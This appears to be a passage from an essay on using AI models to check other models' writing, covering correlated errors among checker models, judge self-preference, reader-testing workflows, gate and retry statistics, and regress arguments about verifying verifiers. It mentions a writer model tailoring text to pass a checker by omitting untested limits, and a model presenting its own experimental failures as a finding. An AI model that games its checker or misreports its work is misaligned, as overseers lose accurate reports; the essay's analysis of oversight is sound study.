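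The engineer puzzled by "slim scan" is an expert who lacks one fact about what happened that morning, and studies of reading level can't show whether a model would notice that gap. A direct test would give real reports to both the reader model and the engineers who requested the work, ask both the same questions, and count how often only the model answered correctly and how often only the engineers did.

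## Errors that checking models share with the models they check

Agreement between a reader model and a writer model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers, because the models learned from much of the same text, even if different companies built them. One model's mistake may therefore look right to the other. If two strangers separately write down the same number plate, they are probably right, because they are unlikely to have misread it in the same way. If both copied it from the same smudged photograph, the second note adds almost nothing. The two models fall somewhere between these cases.

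### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faulty reports. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 20% of 20% of the time, or 4%. More generally, if each checker misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share missed by both = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same fault 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of the time. That is three times the 4% rate for two independent checkers.

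When checkers share errors, a second approval removes less of the remaining risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty, and each checker misses 20% of faulty reports but never rejects a good one. The first checker approves 920 reports, of which 20, or 2.2%, are faulty. A second approval cuts this to 0.4% if the checkers' misses are independent, but only to 1.3% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

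Adding more checkers doesn't catch the faults that all of them miss. Suppose every model misses the same 10% of faults, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. One checker then misses 28% of all faults, which is the shared 10% plus a fifth of the other 90%.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed if each independently misses 20% | Faults missed with a shared 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
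| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

Adding more of these checkers never brings the rate below 10%. The correlation between any two of them is only 0.29, so a developer who had measured one pair could easily expect a third and fourth checker to help more than they do.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap, using two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to each multiple-choice question. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

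When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

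These figures matter when a reader model checks an answer by solving the question itself. Suppose the writer model gets 100 four-option questions wrong and the reader model gets 50 of them wrong too. If the reader chose at random among the wrong options, it would match the writer on about 17 of those 50 and pass the wrong answers. If the two models agreed on 60% of the 50, the reader would pass 30.

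Models would agree more often than random choice predicts, though, if only because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get a trick question wrong also tend to give the same wrong answer. So while the figures show that models' errors are far from independent, they don't establish that models share more errors with each other than people do.

Choosing a checker from another company helped only modestly. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, while each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 more points of agreement. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore agree on their errors more often than two weak models from the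 same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

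If two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both will choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they will agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

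Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

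Some of the errors that strong models appear to share may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake, and this will happen more often with more capable models. A third test by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then measured how far each rating was from a human one. These deviations correlated at about 0.65 between models, but any quirk in the human rating would push every model's deviation in the same direction.

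Both papers also describe models that are now well behind the best, so their results don't show how similar the mistakes of today's leading models are. Given the trend, developers have no reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

### How shared mistakes affect a judge

A model that judges answers without an answer key has to rely on its own answers. Kim and colleagues show the effect of this by using one model's answers as the key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. For some judges, the overestimate was especially large for models from their own company.

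Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A small reader model checking a large writer model is usually in this position. Asking the reader whether the conclusion is correct will therefore produce false alarms on exactly the problems where the writer's extra ability is useful. It is safer to ask the reader what the text claims and how it reaches its conclusion.

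Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of written answers. They took 8,707 questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options and had 39 models answer each one twice, once by choosing from the options and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

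One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Across all pairs of judge and model, models more similar to their judge tended to receive higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Much of that correlation could be fair, since a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good itself. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice versions, which may not exactly match accuracy on the written answers. Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make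 a model less similar to another without making it worse.

No comparable experiment measures shared failures of understanding, but such a failure could arise when both models make an assumption that the user does not. Suppose a writer model reports that "the backup runs at 3" and means 3:00 in Coordinated Universal Time, the usual convention on servers. A reader model that has learned the same convention will fill in the time zone correctly and pass the message. An engineer in Oslo may take 3 to mean local time and expect the backup an hour or two before it runs.

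### Preference for familiar text

Models may also prefer text like their own even when correctness isn't in question. The early paper *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes how GPT-4 and two weaker models scored summaries from one to five. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and one by Claude 2 2.0, the Claude summary got a relative score of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A score below 0.5 means the judge preferred its own summary. GPT-4 was much better than the other two at recognising its own summaries.

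A score of 0.4 doesn't show bias by itself, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists other explanations. A model may favour familiar text, which includes its own. Or it may write in a style it rates highly, in which case it would favour that style whoever used it. Some earlier studies controlled for the quality of the answers and still found a bias towards a model's own judgements and those of related models.

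The same difficulty affects comparisons with human writing. According to *AI Research Briefs*, in 2025 Laurito and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by a machine, about 109 products and 100 scientific papers. GPT-4 chose the machine-written product description 87–88% of the time and the machine-written abstract 77% of the time. Many product descriptions are badly written, so the machine-written one may sometimes have been better.

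Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own text and could increase it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Goel and colleagues that similarity had less influence on larger judges, but the two studies measure different things. A strong judge may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones and still prefer its own wording.

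The size of a model's self-preference depends on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Self-preference is a good reason to be wary of the scores a model gives its own family's work, but it probably varies too much for a developer to correct by subtracting a fixed amount.

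### Judging research without an answer key

Most of these studies used tasks with known right answers. Research proposals have none, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relied on the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study kept only preferences that a researcher was strongly confident about and in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and a model had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

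Claude Fable 5 was the best model at predicting which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of models that work as agents on long practical tasks.

The test has only 92 pairs, however. Coin tosses would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that so few pairs make it difficult to rank the models.

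The human figure also needs care, because it can compare scores from two different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker. Each proposal's score came from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair, and the two scores determined which proposal came out ahead. When the same person had scored both proposals, agreement rose to 83%, but that covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. On the other hand, people gave their scores after a discussion. Before the discussion, and before confident answers were selected, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

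A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable had a fair chance. The commenter estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. Another comment suggests letting several copies of a model debate, as the people had done. Fable did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

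Human agreement isn't ground truth either. Safety researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are probably correlated too, and a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. A test could avoid this by asking models to predict how experiments will turn out, but predicting results is a different skill from judging which experiments are worth doing.

### Where model judges agree with people

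Model judges can also reach the same verdict as experts on difficult work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research by AI models and by well-paid human experts. A model judge preferred the machine-written reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know who had written which review. The model's preference alone would prove little, because models tend to favor model-written text, but that bias can't explain the editors' choice.

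The disagreement between judge models and people is sometimes regular enough to correct. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study in which researchers concluded that models can't be relied on to indicate students' performance accurately. If a model gave every essay five marks too many, a university could subtract five. But no fixed deduction would restore the right order if the model were generous to some essays and fair to others.

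The argument for using model judges is strongest when there would otherwise be no check at all. Even a checker that misses 28% of faults catches the rest, and it can read every report at any hour. The main objections are to treating a judge's approval as independent confirmation and to using more judges as a substitute for different kinds of judges.

### Making a second check more independent

The easiest measure is to use a checking model from a different family, and the leaderboard figures suggest that this helps a little. Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models gained most when the two models in a pair made the least similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. The weaker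 models' labels evidently contained some information that the stronger models lacked.

Giving the checker different information will often help more than using a checker from a different developer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A checker given only the write-up would have found the claim clear and plausible, but even a copy of GPT-6 Astra might have noticed the mistake if it had been given the settings and the raw output.

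Giving the checking model material the user won't see conflicts with the main rule of a reader check, which is to withhold that material. The simplest solution is to run two checks. One model gets only the message, to test whether it can be followed, and another gets the logs and data, to look for mistakes. Neither should see the other's verdict before giving its own, or the second may just repeat the first.

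Tools such as calculators avoid more of these shared errors because they aren't trained on internet text. A calculator would have exposed the wrong division in the paint problem that OpenAI's small verifier misjudged, however persuasive the surrounding text was. Running a program's tests or looking up a figure in a reference table has the same advantage. The model still has to choose the right calculation, because a calculator checks only the arithmetic.

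A developer can find out how much independence they have gained only by testing the checkers on cases with known answers. Suppose a developer plants one fault in each of 200 reports and gives the reports to two checkers. Each checker misses 40 faults, or 20%. If the misses were independent, both checkers would miss about 8 of the same faults. If they both miss 24, the pair's miss rate is 12% and the correlation is 0.5, as in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating against ground truth in this way for every combination of model and judge, since a judge's error rate on one model's work may not apply to another's.

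Planted faults are limited to those that someone thought of. If a model invents them, they will tend to be faults that models can detect, so the test won't reveal faults that all the models overlook. The test set should therefore also include real faults that people found after a report had passed every check, although there will be few of these at first.

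## Reader checks before release in practice

Anthropic publishes a skill called *Doc Co-Authoring Workflow* that includes a reader check anyone can run. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions that a model loads when they are relevant to a task. This one helps people write proposals, technical specifications and similar documents with Claude. A public registry lists about 54,000 installations of it.

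The user begins by telling Claude everything relevant, including rejected alternatives and office politics. The two then build the document section by section. By the end, Claude has so much background that it may not notice what the document leaves out, as with the message about the slim scan. A final stage called "Reader Testing" is meant to find those gaps:

1. Claude predicts 5 to 10 questions that readers would realistically ask.
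2. For each question, it starts a fresh copy of Claude that receives only the document and that question.
3. It summarises what the copies got right and wrong.
4. Another fresh copy looks for ambiguity, false assumptions and contradictions.
5. Claude revises the sections that caused trouble. The document is ready when the fresh copies answer consistently well and find no new gaps.

Claude then recommends that the user reread the document and double-check its facts, because the user is responsible for it. If Claude can't start copies of itself, the user opens a new conversation and asks the questions by hand.

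The test relies on the fresh copy lacking context rather than ability, so the copy needn't be a smaller model. This makes it a good stand-in for colleagues who are as expert as the document's author but missed the meetings. It is a worse stand-in for newcomers, because it will understand technical terms that they don't. Anthropic also expects some people to paste the document into Claude, and the test almost exactly reproduces that use.

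The Claude that helped write the document also chooses the questions and judges the answers, which weakens the check. Its misunderstandings can pass as correct, as with any answer key that the writer model supplies. It also can't write a question about a gap it hasn't noticed, although the open-ended search for ambiguity may find some of those gaps. A user could reduce both problems by writing a few questions and answers before drafting begins.

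Ten questions and one search for ambiguity require 11 separate readings per round, or 55,000 tokens of input for a 5,000-token document, before any rewriting. These checks add little to the work of writing a proposal that took an afternoon, but a lot to that of writing a two-line chat reply.

### Testing instructions on small and large models

Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends a similar loop, in which one copy of Claude helps draft a skill's instructions and a fresh copy uses them on real tasks. In the guide's example, the fresh copy writes a query for a regional sales report but doesn't filter out test accounts, although the instructions mention that rule. The skill's writer then asks the first copy whether the rule should be more prominent. A comprehension question might have missed this problem, because the fresh copy could probably have stated the rule if asked.

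The guide also advises authors to test a skill on every model that will use it. They should check whether the instructions give enough guidance for Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and whether they explain too much for the larger Opus. Haiku is one of the intended readers here, not a stand-in for a person, so its failures matter even if no person would fail in the same way.

A small model's failure doesn't prove that the text is at fault. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, ran about 1,000 tasks based on 500 published skills, each with and without its skill. Having the skill raised Haiku 4.5's average score for following the skill's instructions from 43.6 to 75.3 out of 100, and Opus 4.8's from 59.8 to 88.0. Haiku therefore missed some instructions that Opus followed from the same text. A task with the skill cost 11 cents on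 Haiku and $3.26 on Opus, so adding Haiku to a test costs little.

Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the tasks and scoring rules came from the skills themselves. Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. They excluded skills that require a conversation with the user, which probably ruled out the co-authoring skill.

Adding detail for a small model can also make it perform worse. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model on simulated household tasks, giving them the same advice at three levels of detail. The two largest models did best with the most detail, and the smallest did best with a moderate amount. The second smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did best with no advice. It tended to solve tasks in a few direct steps, and the advice led it to explore or deliberate too much. An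 author who adds explanation after a failure should therefore rerun the test to see whether it helped.

### A readability score

The UK Department for Education used a simpler measure to improve a service that answers questions with AI summaries of user research. Users had found the summaries long and overwhelming. The department told the model to use plain English, explain technical terms and keep sentences short, then compared the old and new summaries using the Hemingway readability score, where a lower score means easier text. The department considers a score of 7 to 8 a useful guide for government web pages.

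When the department tried the instructions in ChatGPT on an existing summary, the summary's score fell from 14 to 8. In the live service, the summary for the same question only got down to 11. Scores improved for four of the five questions tested there and stayed the same for the fifth. According to the department, the style instructions have less effect in the live service because the model also has to find relevant research and link the summary to its sources.

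The department used the score, alongside a review by its content designers, to compare sets of instructions. It did not use the score to block individual summaries, and a limit of 8 would have blocked even the improved one. Blocking summaries by score would be fast, and the same text would always get the same score, which it might not from a model reader. But a subject expert complained that the summaries presented information "as if it's the whole truth, when in fact a lot is missing". Readability scores can't detect missing information, and cutting a summary to improve its score could remove more. The department rewrote the page's disclaimer to direct users to the original research.

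### The author on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for 2027 to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. The video tests whether a person understands the work. AI has made it possible to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* raises a concern about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

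According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This differs from a reader check because it tests the person submitting the work. An author could understand a proof thoroughly and still write an unreadable paper. STOC's *Call for Papers* addresses readability separately, giving substantial weight to clear exposition and allowing the committee to reject opaque papers without a full review.

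A recorded talk is also an imperfect test of whether an author can answer questions, because nobody asks any. The author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Twenty minutes of fluent technical explanation is harder to fake than a written summary, but a five-minute conversation with unexpected questions might reveal more. Such conversations would be much harder to organise for the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list. Even watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

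### What a gate stops

A model reader is much cheaper than a human one, but its false alarms take up people's time. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unclear, and the reader catches 80% of the unclear ones and wrongly stops 10% of the rest. It then stops 135 outputs, of which 95 are false alarms.

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 40 | 10 | 50 |
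| Clear | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of unclear outputs that reach users from 5% to 1.2%. But 95 of the 135 outputs it stops, or 70%, are clear, because most of the outputs it reads are clear. If 200 of the 1,000 had been unclear, the same check would have stopped 240, and two-thirds of those would have been unclear. The check is therefore most useful for a writer model that is often unclear, or for types of output that often are, such as reports after long sessions.

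If a person spends five minutes on each of the 135 stopped outputs, the review takes just over 11 hours, or about 17 minutes for each unclear output caught. The review is worthwhile if an unclear output would waste more than 17 minutes of its readers' time, as a confusing account of a change to important software easily could. It is probably not worthwhile for casual chat. The reader model also delays every output, including the 855 that were clear and passed.

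### Retrying until something passes

It is tempting to save the person's time by letting the system try again. An unclear output has a 20% chance of passing this check. If the system resubmits it without making it clearer, and each try is independent, its chance of passing within *n* tries is:

1 − 0.8^*n*

An unclear output has a 36% chance of passing at least once in two tries, 67% in five and 89% in ten. With up to five tries, about 34 of the 50 unclear outputs reach users instead of 10. Almost all the clear outputs also get through, so there are almost no false alarms, but 3.4% of the released outputs are now unclear, which undoes more than half of the improvement from the check.

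Real tries are unlikely to be fully independent, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If the reader model always gave the same text the same verdict, resubmitting the text would leave the figure at 20%. Small changes in wording could still let an unclear text through by luck.

Rewriting helps only to the extent that it fixes the problem. If each rewrite makes an unclear draft clear half the time and never makes a clear one unclear, about a third of the unclear outputs, 16 or 17 of the 50, would still be released unclear within five tries. If each output had instead gone to a competent person after its first failure, only the 10 that passed the first check would have been released unclear.

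The system could instead require two independent readers to approve a text. Only two of the 50 unclear outputs would then pass, but the check would also reject about 180 clear ones. A simpler precaution is to limit the number of tries and record how many each output needed, because a pass on the fifth try is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes a translation system in which automatic reviewers checked each passage and up to three cycles of revision were allowed. Its developers later cut the limit to two because the third cycle added little.

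### Writing for the checker

Repeated checking also encourages the writer model to tailor its text to the reader model. Besides adding needless definitions, the writer can answer the questions that come up in every round one by one, producing text that passes the test but reads like a questionnaire.

A writer model can also easily pass the check by leaving out whatever confused the reader model. Suppose the repaired file scanner works on local disks, but nobody has tested it on network drives. The sentence "The file scanner no longer freezes" is clearer than one that mentions both kinds of disk, and a reader model will correctly report its meaning. The user may then rely on the scanner for network drives, where it could still freeze. To prevent this, someone who knows all the facts should include questions about limits and exceptions, and the system should hide some questions from the writer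 model.

Making a text longer is also risky. In *SkillsBench* (2026), carefully chosen skills raised models' success on 87 tasks by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and concise instructions worked better than exhaustive documentation. Anthropic's co-authoring workflow includes a check on length during revision. After three rounds without substantial changes, Claude asks whether the user can remove anything without losing important information.

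### What the users of these checks have measured

Anthropic has published no figures on how often its reader testing finds real problems or raises false alarms, or on whether people understand the tested documents better. Installation counts show that people find the co-authoring skill attractive, but they don't show whether its last stage works. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes related tools that test skills with fresh copies of Claude and compare versions without revealing which is which. It reports only that Claude became better at loading the right skill at the right time for five of six public skills.

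The Department for Education says its changes made the page easier to use, but gives no figures on what users understood. STOC will not announce its decisions until 1 February 2027. It introduced the videos at the same time as public submissions, named authors and a limit of five papers per person, so any improvement will be hard to attribute to the videos.

The translation study did ask people to judge text that had passed an automatic gate. Readers made thirty comparisons between a machine translation of a book excerpt and the published human translation, and they still preferred the human translations. These comparisons measure the quality of the whole system, but they don't show how much the gate contributed.

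Comprehension questions can also be too easy to measure anything. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), four people read 20 paragraphs from research papers, each in one of two versions written by GPT-6 Astra, and answered two questions about each paragraph. They got every question right for both versions. A release check with questions that easy would have passed both versions, and a developer might have taken the perfect scores as proof that the writing was clear.

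*KnowledgeGain* (2026) uses model readers more cautiously. It scores large numbers of science news articles with simulated readers tuned to match people's answers, and leaves the final validation to people. A company that already runs a reader check could likewise collect the missing data from people. Where a misunderstanding would do little harm, it could release a small random sample of the messages the check stopped. It could then ask the recipients of those messages, and of a sample that passed, what each message told them to do.

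## The regress argument: who verifies the verifier?

A company that asks people what its messages told them is using those people to check its reader model. Another model would be faster and cheaper, but its verdicts could be wrong too, and somebody would have to check them. This suggests an argument against trusting the reader model at all:

1. The reader model's verdict could be wrong.
2. Nobody should rely on a verdict that could be wrong unless they can also rely on another verifier's approval of it.
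3. The other verifier is a language model as well, so its approval is one more verdict that could be wrong.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of approvals.
5. Therefore, nobody should rely on the reader model's verdict.

Reader models certainly make mistakes. OpenAI's small verifier, for one, accepted a solution that divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25.

The demand that another verifier approve the first is harder to defend. A cook who doubts a kitchen thermometer can check it without a second one by putting it in ice water and seeing whether it reads 0°C. A developer can likewise test a reader model on messages that real users have already understood or misunderstood.

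It is also unclear whether every verdict needs approval or only the reader model does. If every verdict needs it, 1,000 messages need 1,000 approvals, and each of those needs another. If only the model needs it, one good test can cover thousands of later verdicts, provided the later messages resemble those in the test.

The next verifier is a language model only because the developer chose one. Calculators, people and measured results can also check a model's work. They can be wrong too, but for different reasons than a language model.

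A short series of verifiers can be useful even though nobody can complete an endless one, but only if each approval adds something of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the worry with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Everyone can say where their sugar came from, but nobody ever supplied any. A series of models has the same problem if the only reason to trust each model is that the next one approved it, and less of a problem if someone has measured how often each model is right.

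Whether the conclusion holds also depends on what it means to rely on a verdict. If it means being certain of the verdict, the conclusion is true, but it applies equally to thermometers, blood tests and human editors. The argument doesn't establish the conclusion if relying on a verdict only means being confident enough to send a user a message about a file scanner.

### Three questions about one verdict

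People who ask whether they can trust a reader model may want to know whether its verdict is right, whether it ran the right test, or whether anyone has understood its report. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

Suppose a developer gives a reader model a page of BabelTele, a notation of emoji, arrows and mixed languages that models can read but students struggle with. The reader model answers every question correctly, so the system records a pass. The answers were graded correctly, but testing a model was the wrong test for a page that a person has to read. A second model that regraded the answers would only confirm the pass. The developer would have to compare the reader model's results with people's results to discover the mistake.

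The risk that the user won't understand the verdict is peculiar to comprehension checks. Someone who checks a sum with a calculator rarely has trouble understanding the result. A reader check exists because people often can't follow what models write, and the check's report is also written by a model. A user who was baffled by the original message may be just as baffled by a report such as "Unresolved reference: slim-scan. Antecedent outside supplied context." Even "pass" can mislead a user who takes it to mean that the scanner works, when it means only that the message about the scanner is clear.

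A cautious developer might have another reader model test the report, and then worry about that model's report as well. This series is easy to stop because a report can be much shorter and simpler than the text it describes. The message might run to 2,000 words, while the report could be one of five fixed sentences, such as "The reader could not tell what was repaired." The developer can test those five sentences on users once and then keep using them. Fixed sentences give less detail than a fresh explanation of each failure, but the developer can be sure that people can read them. They don't show that the verdict is right or that the test was a good one.

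### An endless chain, a circle or a bare assumption

Sextus Empiricus reports the regress argument in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of ancient Greek scepticism, as part of a set of arguments for suspending judgement. If someone offers a proof, a critic can ask for a proof of that proof. The reasons may then go on forever, leaving the argument with no starting point. They may form a circle, in which the proof depends on what it was supposed to prove. Or the speaker may stop at a claim and assume it without proof. Philosophers call this choice between three unattractive options a trilemma.

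A developer who relies only on models has the same three options. Model B can check model A, model C can check model B, and so on until the budget runs out. Models A and B can check each other. Or the developer can declare model C reliable and stop there.

Sextus has three objections to stopping at an assumption, and all of them apply to model C. First, an opponent can assume the opposite with just as much right. Second, an assumption is suspect even if it is true, because it hasn't been proved, and if it is false, whatever rests on it is unsound. Third, anyone who is allowed to assume things might as well assume the original claim. In the same way, a developer who is willing to trust model C without evidence might as well trust the writer model without evidence and skip the checks.

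Philosophers who reject scepticism have defended each of the three options in some form.

*Infinitists* accept the endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they agree that every chain of reasons anyone actually gives comes to an end, but deny that any reason is immune to further challenge. They hold that a longer chain can provide more justification. For a system of checkers, this means no verifier is beyond question, and the developer should add a check whenever someone raises a good doubt about the last one.

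The traditional objections, which go back to Aristotle, are that a finite mind can't grasp infinitely many reasons and that an endless chain doesn't explain where justification comes from. Some philosophers reply that the chain still accounts for each member, even if it can't account for the whole series. That might satisfy someone who wants to know why model B relies on model A, but it won't satisfy a developer who wants to know whether the system works.

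Infinitists also require that the chain of reasons never repeat, which would rule out many real systems. Asking a fresh copy of the same model to approve a verdict comes close to giving the same reason twice. Using models from different companies reduces the repetition, but those models still share many errors.

*Coherentism* allows beliefs to support one another. In its more popular version, a belief is justified by belonging to a set of beliefs that fit together, so no single belief has to support all the others. A coherentist developer would check whether the message, the reader model's answers, the command log and the user's next actions agree. For example, a message that the scanner no longer freezes, a log of a completed scan and an end to the user's complaints would support one another.

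Agreement between pieces of evidence counts for much less when they share a source. A writer model, a reader model and a grader may all interpret "the backup runs at 3" in the same time zone, and they will then agree even if the engineer assumes a different one. The log and the user's behaviour help because neither comes from a model's reading of the message.

According to *foundationalism*, the traditional majority view, the regress does stop, but the stopping point doesn't have to be arbitrary. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, for example because they report a present sensation or come from a reliable faculty such as memory. The equivalent for checkers is something the developer can accept without another model's approval, such as a measured outcome.

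Infinitists object that a critic can still ask why anyone should trust memory, or the measurement. The developer may have a good answer, such as that the measuring device agreed with two others last week, but a measurement can be accurate before anyone defends it. A thermometer that reads 0°C in ice water was accurate before the cook tested it. The philosophical dispute is largely about what entitles a person to a belief, while the user of a reader check mainly needs the verdicts to be right often enough. To that end, a developer can combine parts of all three replies by stopping at a check whose accuracy has been measured, looking for agreement among several kinds of evidence, and checking further when someone finds a problem.

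### Guards who watch each other

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the regress in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his lecture for the 2007 Nobel prize in economics. The Roman poet Juvenal had asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. A second set of guards would need a third, and so on, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available" (Hurwicz, 2007). Yet people enforce many rules reasonably well.

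Hurwicz describes one arrangement in which three guards watch each other in a circle. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Every guard is therefore watched without anyone being at the top. The circle works provided that being watched makes a guard behave honestly.

Guards can protect a treasure by watching each other, because a guard who expects to be caught has a reason not to steal. Circular proofs fail because basing two claims on each other has no effect on whether either is true.

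Three language models checking each other in a circle would gain this benefit only if being checked changed their behavior. It can do so in training, where a writer model that loses reward whenever a verifier catches a flaw will produce fewer flaws of the kind the verifier catches. But in an ordinary release check, the reader model doesn't learn from case to case, so the prospect of review by another model doesn't improve its verdict.

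Hurwicz's guards also differ from models in how they fail. His lecture is about corrupt guards, who knowingly break the rules for gain. A reader model that fails to flag an ambiguous time has usually not noticed the ambiguity, so rewarding honesty will not help it report the problem. Models that share a blind spot can check one another and still all miss the same error.

Guards may also collude. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who gave a share to their own supervisors. Another level of supervision would only have added another person to pay. Higher officials, who wanted promotion and had reason to fear the blame, ended the scheme with a sting operation. In a sting, investigators arrange a case in which they already know what an honest official would do, so they don't have to take anyone's word for how the official behaved. Developers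 test checkers in a similar way, by planting faults.

Voters provide another way out of the regress. They can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt guards, and they have a reason to, because they suffer when the guards fail. People who read a writer model's messages are in a similar position. An engineer who loses an hour to a confusing report knows that the check failed and can complain or stop using the system. But voters and engineers can act only on failures they notice. If a clear message doesn't mention that nobody tested the scanner on network drives, the user may not find out for months, or may never connect the lost files with the message.

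### Judging the plan instead of the work

Someone who hands difficult work to a more capable system may not recognize a mistake, whereas Hurwicz's guards at least know what theft looks like. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* discusses this problem for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It introduces the problem with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks outsourcing usually goes this way when people couldn't do the mental work themselves.

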